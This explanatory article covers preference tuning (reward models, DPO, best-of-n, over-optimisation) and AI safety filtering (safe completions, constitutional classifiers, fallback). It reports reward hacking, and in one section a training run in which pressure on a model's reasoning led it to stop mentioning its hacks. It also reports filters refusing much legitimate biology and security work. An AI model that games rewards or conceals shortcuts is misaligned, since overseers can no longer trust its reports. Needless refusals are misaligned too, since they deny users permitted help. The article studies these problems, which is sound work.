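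However, different sets of preferences can produce the same gap of 0.5. A 62% majority could mean that every rater slightly prefers A and chooses a little inconsistently, or that 62% of raters firmly want support and 38% firmly want advice.

The formula also can't represent circular majority preferences. Two thirds of raters may prefer A to B, two thirds B to D and two thirds D to A, even if each rater is consistent. The best fit then gives all three answers the same score. Lambert adds that raters' preferences drift as they label more examples, and that the way an interface displays the options can influence their choices. He still considers Bradley–Terry an approximation that often works well.

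### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in place, a developer could train the language model simply to get the highest possible score. In the toy model, every user would then receive A. In a real model, this would also favour any strange text that the reward model happened to overrate. Preference tuning therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The tuned model $\pi$ should maximise

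$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling:

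$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward of any one answer gives

$$r = \beta \left(\log \pi^* - \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \log Z\right)$$

Putting this expression into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

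The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible tuned model.

For the brother, $\beta = 1$ means multiplying A's reference probability of 0.20 by $e^2$, B's 0.30 by $e^{1.5}$, C's 0.10 by $e^{-1}$ and D's 0.40 by 1. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.45 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.01 for C and 0.12 for D. The penalised total is 1.18, compared with 0.75 for leaving the model unchanged and 0.39 for always giving A. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.63.

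The formula closely resembles the one for temperature, with rewards in place of logits and the reference model as the starting point. A low $\beta$ sharpens the raters' preferences just as a low temperature sharpens the model's distribution. If the reference model gave A and B equal probability, $\beta = 1$ would preserve the raters' 62:38 split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same half-point reward gap multiplies A's odds against B by 148. In the full example, A's share rises to 99%, and B almost disappears, although 38% of raters would have chosen it and nobody found it a bad answer.

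The penalty also limits how far tuning can promote rare text. At $\beta = 1$, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million would need to score 12.6 points higher than B to become as likely as B. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would need to score only about 1.3 points higher.

In practice nobody can compute $Z$, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by sampling answers from the current model, scoring them and adjusting the weights to make the better ones more probable. It estimates the penalty from the same samples by subtracting each answer's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the current one. At the exact solution, reward minus this penalty is about 1.18 for all four answers, so shifting probability between them would not raise the average.

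### Learning directly from comparisons

The expression for the reward has another use. Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses this to train the language model on comparisons without building a reward model first. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, with a quantity *h* in place of the score:

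$$-\log \sigma\big(h(y_c) - h(y_r)\big), \qquad h(y) = \beta \left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The value $h(y)$ acts as an implicit reward for an answer. With $\beta = 1$, A's probability in the toy model rose from 0.20 to 0.45, a log-ratio of 0.82, and B's rose from 0.30 to 0.41, a log-ratio of 0.32. The difference is 0.50, exactly the gap between their rewards. The measure of quality is therefore how much tuning has changed an answer's log-probability. D can remain more probable than C, but this doesn't imply that raters like D.

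Each training step raises the log-probability of the answer the rater chose relative to the one the rater rejected. The step is larger when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's reward rises above the rejected one's.

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, a weakness Lambert calls preference displacement. If a rater chose A over B and training moved A from 0.20 to 0.15 and B from 0.30 to 0.10, the margin would improve by 0.81, but a quarter of all probability would have gone to other answers that the rater never saw. The practical effect isn't well understood, but it may help explain why reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better. Methods that sample fresh answers during training can reveal where the missing probability went. Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start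 with DPO because it is simple, and he considers the data and the initial model far more important than the choice of algorithm.

### Judges, constitutions and rubrics

Much of the preference feedback now comes from other models rather than people. Most popular public datasets for DPO contain comparisons in which a strong model picked the better answer. Model judges cost much less than people, but researchers have found that they can be inconsistent and can favour longer answers and text that resembles their own.

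Some datasets don't need a judge. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers labelled answers from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B as chosen and answers from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as rejected. The theory is that a clear difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the answers. This seems to work, but the "preference" labels reflect only an assumption that bigger models write better answers. Lambert notes that companies still widely regard human data as a major advantage.

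Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic feedback, put the standard in writing. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to principles such as "Is the answer truthful?", and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using a principle, and its choices replace human ratings in preference tuning. Early judge models chose by log-probability. The prompt ended with "The answer is:", and the software checked whether "A" or "B" was the more likely next token. Current judge models usually explain their reasoning before they choose.

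Rubrics are more specific, since developers usually generate one for each prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Hard rules require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. A judge scores each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward. Rubrics became popular in 2025 as a way to bring some of the precision of maths training to tasks without a definite answer.

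A rubric for the brother example might award 5 points for suggesting that the user find out why he hasn't paid and 3 for a concrete next step, and deduct 2 for stating his motives as fact. B would get 8 points and A would get −2. Since 62% of raters preferred A, whoever writes the rubric can overrule the majority, though that may well be an improvement.

For maths and programming, developers can often avoid using preferences. Software compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. Lambert lists training on such rewards as a separate stage, alongside supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and expects investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning to benefit preference tuning too. Advice about a family loan can't be checked this way when the model writes it, though hindsight feedback is an attempt to provide a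 similar check later.

### Best-of-n

A developer can also apply preferences after training. Best-of-*n* draws *n* answers from the language model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the language model's weights, so the developer can replace the reward model or adjust *n* at any time.

In the toy model, best-of-*n* returns A if at least one of the *n* drafts is A, so A's probability is $1 - 0.8^n$. This is 59% with four drafts and 97% with sixteen.

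| | Reference model | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "he is using you" | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| B, ask him what happened | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| C, refusal | 0.10 | 0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| D, "it depends" | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.06 | <0.01 |

Best-of-4 has nearly the same effect as tuning with $\beta$ a little above 0.5. However, best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores. If A scored 1.51 and B 1.50, raters would be almost evenly split between them, but best-of-16 would still return A 97% of the time.

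The distance from the reference model has a simple limit. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, rescale the scores so that a single draft is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* drafts to land at *u*, one of them must land there and the other *n* − 1 must fall below it. The density is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is

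$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/*n*. When a model has only a few possible answers, each one covers a range of *u*, and the formula becomes an upper bound. For best-of-4, the bound is 0.64, while the true value in the toy model is 0.57. The bound grows slowly, to 1.84 for 16 drafts and 5.24 for 512, while the compute needed to generate the drafts grows in proportion to *n*.

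Khalaf and colleagues also study gentler versions of best-of-*n*. Soft best-of-*n* picks a draft at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$. If the four drafts were D, B, D and A, ordinary best-of-4 would always deliver A, while the soft version with $\lambda = 1$ would deliver A 53% of the time, B 32% and D 14%. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of drafts and delivers the best. With uniformly distributed rewards, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average reward, so without any training it comes very close to the ideal result of preference tuning.

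Outsiders can't easily tell how often chatbots use best-of-*n*. Lambert writes that related techniques are common in "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, but he doesn't name any. Its use in training is better documented. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest and fine-tune the model on them. OpenAI's WebGPT, an early Anthropic assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat all used this method. It requires extra answers only during training, instead of on every request.

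### When a higher score means a worse answer

Both methods favor answers with high scores, and some of those scores are high because of errors in the reward model. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the toy model has a fifth answer, E, that it gives once in a thousand tries. E congratulates the user on being the only decent person in the family. The reward model scores E at 5, but its true value is −3. The other four scores are accurate.

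| Drafts | Chance of delivering E | Average reward-model score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.03 | 1.91 |
| 512 | 40% | 3.20 | about 0 |

With up to 16 drafts, the search mostly replaces D with A and B. Beyond some point, more drafts mainly lead it to E. Preference tuning carries the same risk, since it would give E about 4% of the probability with $\beta = 1$ and 56% with $\beta = 0.5$.

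Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller ones on data it labelled. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n*, the large model's score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the small reward model. Making the small models larger or training them on more data moved the peak to a higher *d*.

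Khalaf and colleagues later proved that, under fairly broad conditions, the true reward under best-of-*n* has at most one turning point as *n* grows. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which slightly overstates the result, since the true reward may also keep improving. A developer who finds a peak can stop increasing *n* there. Their algorithm for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores. True scores are easy to get for arithmetic but much harder for advice.

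In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and used a reward model to select among them. On the GSM8K maths problems, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512.

Their remedy is based on the assumption that reward models are least reliable on unusual text. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they use its error as a measure of how unusual an answer is and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. They trained the network only on GSM8K questions but also tested it on harder maths and varied reasoning tasks.

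| Benchmark | Reward model, best accuracy at any *n* | Reward model, 512 drafts | Reward minus error, 512 drafts | Lowest error only, 512 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The method in the last column ignores the reward and picks the most typical answer. On the two harder benchmarks, this worked better than using the reward model in any form, which gives some support to the previous section's case for the model's own distribution. Accuracies on those benchmarks are so low that answer formatting may account for part of the collapse. The language model and reward models were also small, so the results don't show how much companies lose with their much larger ones.

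Over-optimisation is less dramatic in chatbots but easier to recognise. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!", needless hedging, excessive apologies and flattery. The best-known case of flattery is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in 2025. He also cites a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each. They then tuned a language model to score well on one reward model, and after about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that score stopped carrying over to the other. A second reward model can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias that all the raters share, because both halves contain it.

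### A taste for typical text

One such bias favours familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters tended to prefer the one a pretrained model considered more probable. Psychologists have long known that people like what they can process easily, so this isn't very surprising. It has a large effect once it enters the KL objective, though. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus a bonus for typicality:

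$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference probabilities now have an exponent greater than one, which acts like a temperature below one on whole answers. If the four answers about the brother were equally good and $\alpha$ equalled $\beta$, the exponent would be 2, equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. The raters' preferences would then raise the probability of D, "it depends", to 0.53, even though nobody thought it the best advice, and the refusal would almost disappear.

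The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it pulls the tuned model towards the reference model's probabilities, which the bias exaggerates. A smaller $\beta$ makes the exponent larger.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers together with their probabilities, a workaround that needs no retraining. A request for one answer tends to return the most typical reply, whereas a request for a distribution recovers more of the variety the model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly. Yu and colleagues' remedy instead favours typical answers. The two results are compatible, because unusual reasoning in a maths problem is often a mistake, while an unusual line may be the best part of a poem. A developer who sets one penalty for all prompts will probably handle either maths or creative writing badly.

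### Training on the reasoning

A score can also change how a model describes its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The concern was reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

Cheng (2026) quotes the measurements in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

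This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. But Google also did a similar run without access to the model's thoughts, and in that run the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. Anyone who judged that first run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

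## Choosing what breaks no rule: safe completions and filters

Raters' preferences are a poor guide when a request is dangerous. Someone who asks how to make a poison would prefer a full recipe to a lecture, and a reward model fitted only to such preferences would score the recipe highly. Providers therefore write content policies that list what an answer must not contain. They train the model to follow these policies and use filters to check its answers once it is deployed.

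Safety training used to mostly teach models when to refuse. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to give safe completions, answers that help as far as the content policy allows. This is probably the clearest published case of output-focused design, which means choosing responses or training models based on what a response says rather than what happens after someone reads it.

### Why judge the answer and not the person asking

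OpenAI's plain-language account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, opens with a question about igniting a firework display. The person asking might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building a bomb, and the prompt doesn't make clear which. Such questions, which OpenAI calls dual-use, are especially common in biology and cybersecurity.

A model trained to refuse has to guess whether the user means harm. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the paper that introduced safe completions, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with refusal training, two requests for the same information about pyrotechnics. One was worded slightly more suspiciously than the other. o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the other outright.

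OpenAI's alternative is to judge the answer, and the case for it is strong. An answer that contains nothing useful for doing harm is safe to give even to a malicious user, so the provider doesn't need to know who is asking. The provider can also check the full text of an answer against a written policy, whereas it can only infer the user's purpose. Finally, the model can vary how much detail it gives. Under refusal training, policy writers had to choose between refusing all virology questions and risking dangerous answers to some of them. A model that controls its level of detail can explain the general science and leave out the laboratory procedure.

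Safe completions can give honest users less than they need. If an answer has to be safe for the worst person who might have asked, a licensed pyrotechnician gets the same general answer as everyone else. In the paper's example, GPT-5 declines to give figures, refers the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to draft a checklist for suppliers. This is more useful than o3's one-line refusal, but a professional would still have to find the figures elsewhere.

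OpenAI's policy still considers intent when a user states a clear wish to do harm. It tells the model to refuse politely in that case, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable. For example, a user who announces a plan to blow up a building would be refused even a general overview.

### Helpfulness times safety

In the first of two training stages, developers attach the relevant policy to a prompt, instruct a reasoning model to consult it, and record the model's chain of thought and answer. A judge model that also has the policy discards unsafe examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the new model on the remaining examples, so it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

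OpenAI had used this procedure before, with a choice between complying and refusing. The new version has three response modes:

- A **direct answer** deals with the question in full, when doing so poses no material risk.
- A **safe completion** gives general, non-operational guidance, when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it outright.
- A **refusal with redirection** declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives, when the model can't safely help even in part.

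The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, each of which gives a score between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's wider goals and well-being, for example through good alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

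$$r = h \times s$$

Here are some invented scores for three answers to a dual-use question.

| Answer | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The general answer earns by far the highest reward. The bare refusal earns only a third as much, although it complies perfectly. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might have a helpfulness of 0.5 and so earn a reward of 0.5.

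Multiplying the two scores works much better than averaging them. The most dangerous possible answer, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, gets zero when the scores are multiplied, but it would get 0.5 if they were averaged, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 0.6.

However, the product doesn't impose a strict limit. In this example, full detail scores higher than general guidance whenever its safety score is above 0.6. If the safety model treats a detailed answer as a minor violation and gives it 0.7, the product is also 0.7, and training favours the minor violation over full compliance. Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but a strict rule would give zero to every answer below some level of safety.

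The graded score has an advantage over a strict rule because it rewards the model for making a bad answer less bad. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.3 at the same helpfulness triples the reward. A strict rule might give both answers zero, and the model would learn nothing from the difference.

The two reward models score only the prompt and the final response, not the chain of thought. This is probably wise, since a penalty on written reasoning can train a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

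### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair was built with a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in the type of safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in architecture, training data and general ability.

The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. They classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model marked each answer safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

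In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the refusal model on the other two types. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer on all three types, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled result is better evidence for the method, because the production gains include the effects of everything else OpenAI improved between o3 and GPT-5.

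Helpfulness also rose, most of all on malicious prompts, where it increased by more than a full point in the controlled pair. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education or general well-being advice 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal 3. A model that replaces "I can't help with that" with a paragraph about risks therefore gains a point by definition. The result shows that the model learned the new style of refusal, but not that anyone found the advice useful.

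The controlled safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that allows small violations in helpful answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports mixed results for gpt-5-main, the faster GPT-5 model. It was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit topics, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the exploitative answers by hand and found that the violations were of low severity.

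To measure severity more systematically, Yuan and colleagues had a model grade the unsafe answers without seeing the policy. The scale combined how bad the harm could be with how likely it was. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be milder.

The clearest figures come from a separate set of 620 biology prompts. Most requested information that could be dangerous if given in full detail, while some only looked dangerous. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its rate of moderate- or high-harm answers across all prompts fell proportionally more than these percentages suggest. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

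The automatic safety grader applied the same kind of policy that the models had learned from, so it might miss the same problems they did. As a partial check, three to five human reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written which answer.

| | Share of answers that reviewers called safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
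|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Clearly unsafe answers, the worst category, fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed helpfulness and safety together.

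This is good evidence that safe completions produce answers that look better to model graders and people, with little or no loss of safety. But all of these judges rated the answers by reading them, without observing what users did next.

### A forecast about the reader

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing along with its training method. The test used to be whether a prompt requested advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to harmful action. Relevant factors include step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, disclosure of sensitive data and help with ideas. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known methods used by car thieves, but not highly actionable support for stealing a car.

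This is a sensible standard, but whether an answer lowers the barrier depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and whether they could have found the same information in a minute with a search engine. The reward model receives only the prompt and the final response, so it has to estimate how much the answer would help from how specific it is.

The level of detail in an answer is often a good guide to its risk, especially for weapons, where a lack of detail stops most people. It is less reliable elsewhere. For example, an abusive former partner might need only a street name to find someone, and a novice may be unable to use ten pages of chemistry.

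OpenAI is therefore right that a grader can check the content of an answer more easily than a user's intent. But the new policy depends on the answer's effects, which are as hard to check as intent. The experiments measure how well models and reviewers agree about the likely harm, not how accurately they predict it. For biological weapons, predicting harm from the text is the only acceptable option, since nobody should run the experiment that would test the prediction.

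### How a filter reads an answer

Even a well-trained model sometimes breaks the rules, so providers add filters. Most are classifiers, models that estimate the probability that text violates a policy. An input check runs on the prompt before the model answers. An output check runs on the answer as it streams, usually on a batch of tokens at a time, and can cut it off. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the company's API has reported such interruptions since the Claude 4 models.

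Customers can add their own checks. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature for business customers that sends each employee's prompt to the customer's security server. The model starts only after the server allows the prompt.

Anthropic has also described its filters in unusual detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version. Developers write a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language, use it to generate synthetic examples of permitted and forbidden text, and train classifiers on those examples. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain chemical weapons.

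The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced these with an "exchange classifier" that judges each batch of output together with the prompt. The same paragraph can be harmless in reply to one question and dangerous in reply to another, so checking the output alone misses too much. In adversarial testing, the change cut serious breaches from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the filter needed about 50% more compute.

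To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work between two classifiers. A cheap one screens every exchange, and a stronger one examines only what the first has flagged. The first can be oversensitive without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second look instead of a refusal. In one version, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If the second costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

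$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe takes numbers from the guarded model's layers for each token *t*, written $\psi_t$, combines them into a weighted sum and converts the result into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

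Here σ is the same function that turned score gaps into preferences in the Bradley–Terry model. Training finds only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The model has already done most of the computation, so running the probe adds very little.

This kind of probe can react too strongly to a single unusual token, so the researchers train it on the average logit over a window of several tokens. Suppose the four tokens in a window have logits of 6, −4, −4 and −4. The first token alone would give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average logit is −1.5, which gives 18%.

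Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that each catches things the other misses.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the level at which the software blocks an answer. Let *H* be the cost of delivering a harmful answer and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. If the probability of harm is *p*, blocking costs $(1-p)R$ on average and delivering costs $pH$. Blocking is the better choice when

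$$pH > (1-p)R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+H}$$

If a harmful answer is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 0.001, so the filter should block even an answer that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless. For biological weapons, where *H* could be enormous, many wrongful refusals may be acceptable.

Nobody can put a precise figure on *H*, however, so engineers tend to start from the number of refusals they can accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the first-stage classifier, which uses little compute, they instead chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests, which resulted in a 10% escalation rate.

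If real attempts to get dangerous information are rare, most of the exchanges that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose that 10 in a million exchanges are real attempts, and that the filter catches nearly all of them while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. It would block about 10 real attempts and 500 harmless exchanges, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes, even though it made the right decision in 99.95% of cases.

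### What filters cost and how often they err

Anthropic's figures show a large improvement between the two generations.

| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Additional computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The change reduces wrongful refusals from 3,800 to 500 per million harmless requests. The newer figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the classifier ran on real conversations without affecting them. Cunningham and colleagues report it as the share of traffic that the system flagged. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get harmful answers, so the true rate of wrongful refusals could be a little lower.

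A filter's flag rate per exchange makes interruptions seem rarer than they feel to users. If flags were random, a 0.05% rate would interrupt about 1% of conversations with 20 exchanges. Flags aren't random, though, and a microbiologist probably triggers a biology filter far more often than someone planning holidays.

The filters block most attacks. The first generation reduced the success rate of attempts to get forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the second generation and found one serious vulnerability. People with enough skill and time can still get past filters. Providers also monitor accounts and ban some users.

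### What happens after a block

When a classifier stops an answer, the developer's software receives an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal". A refusal by the model itself can have the same stop reason, but Anthropic also returns a category that identifies which classifier stopped the answer. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, lists five categories.

| Category | What the request might do | Charge if the refusal comes before any output |
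|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Enable harm such as malware | No |
| Biology | Enable harm such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| Frontier language models | Help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| General harms | Breach another part of the usage policy | No |

For every category except reasoning extraction, the guide warns that legitimate work can also trigger the classifier. Developers always pay for an answer that a filter interrupts partway, including the tokens already sent, even though Anthropic advises discarding the partial text. In September 2026, the company resumed charging for three types of refusal that arrive before any output. It says it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It chose categories in which it measures few false positives, but a researcher whose legitimate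 request is refused in one of them still pays.

Unlike the other categories, the one for competing models enforces Anthropic's commercial terms. Its safeguards in Claude Fable 5 were originally invisible to users. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The rules that an answer must not break can therefore include ones that protect the provider. A user who receives a weaker answer without an explanation cannot tell which kind of rule is responsible.

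Developers can turn on fallback, which sends a refused request to another model, usually a less capable one. Since July 2026, they have been able to let Anthropic choose that model based on the refusal category. They can instead name up to three models themselves. Some categories have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands.

If the filter interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent, so the user may receive an answer that two models wrote. Without streaming, the fallback model starts the answer from the beginning.

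After a fallback, the system sends further requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, to avoid another attempt that would probably fail. A nurse who triggers the biology filter once and then asks for help with a staff rota may get the weaker model for both. The response includes the name of the model that produced it, but the nurse will see this only if the developer displays it.

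Fallback also justifies a stricter filter, because it makes wrongly flagging a request less harmful. If a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad for an innocent user as a refusal, *R* falls by four fifths, and the threshold in the earlier example drops from 0.001 to about 0.0002. This may help explain why Anthropic accepted such sensitive filters on Fable 5.

### Stricter filters for stronger models

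The website Understanding AI titled its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release to the general public.

At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But outside testers had a different experience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

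These figures are consistent because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking. A filter can leave 95% of all sessions alone and still make the product almost useless to a particular profession.

Anthropic has since relaxed some of the restrictions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The company expected users to notice the difference on everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms. If the updated filter still catches what it should, most of the earlier biology fallbacks were unnecessary.

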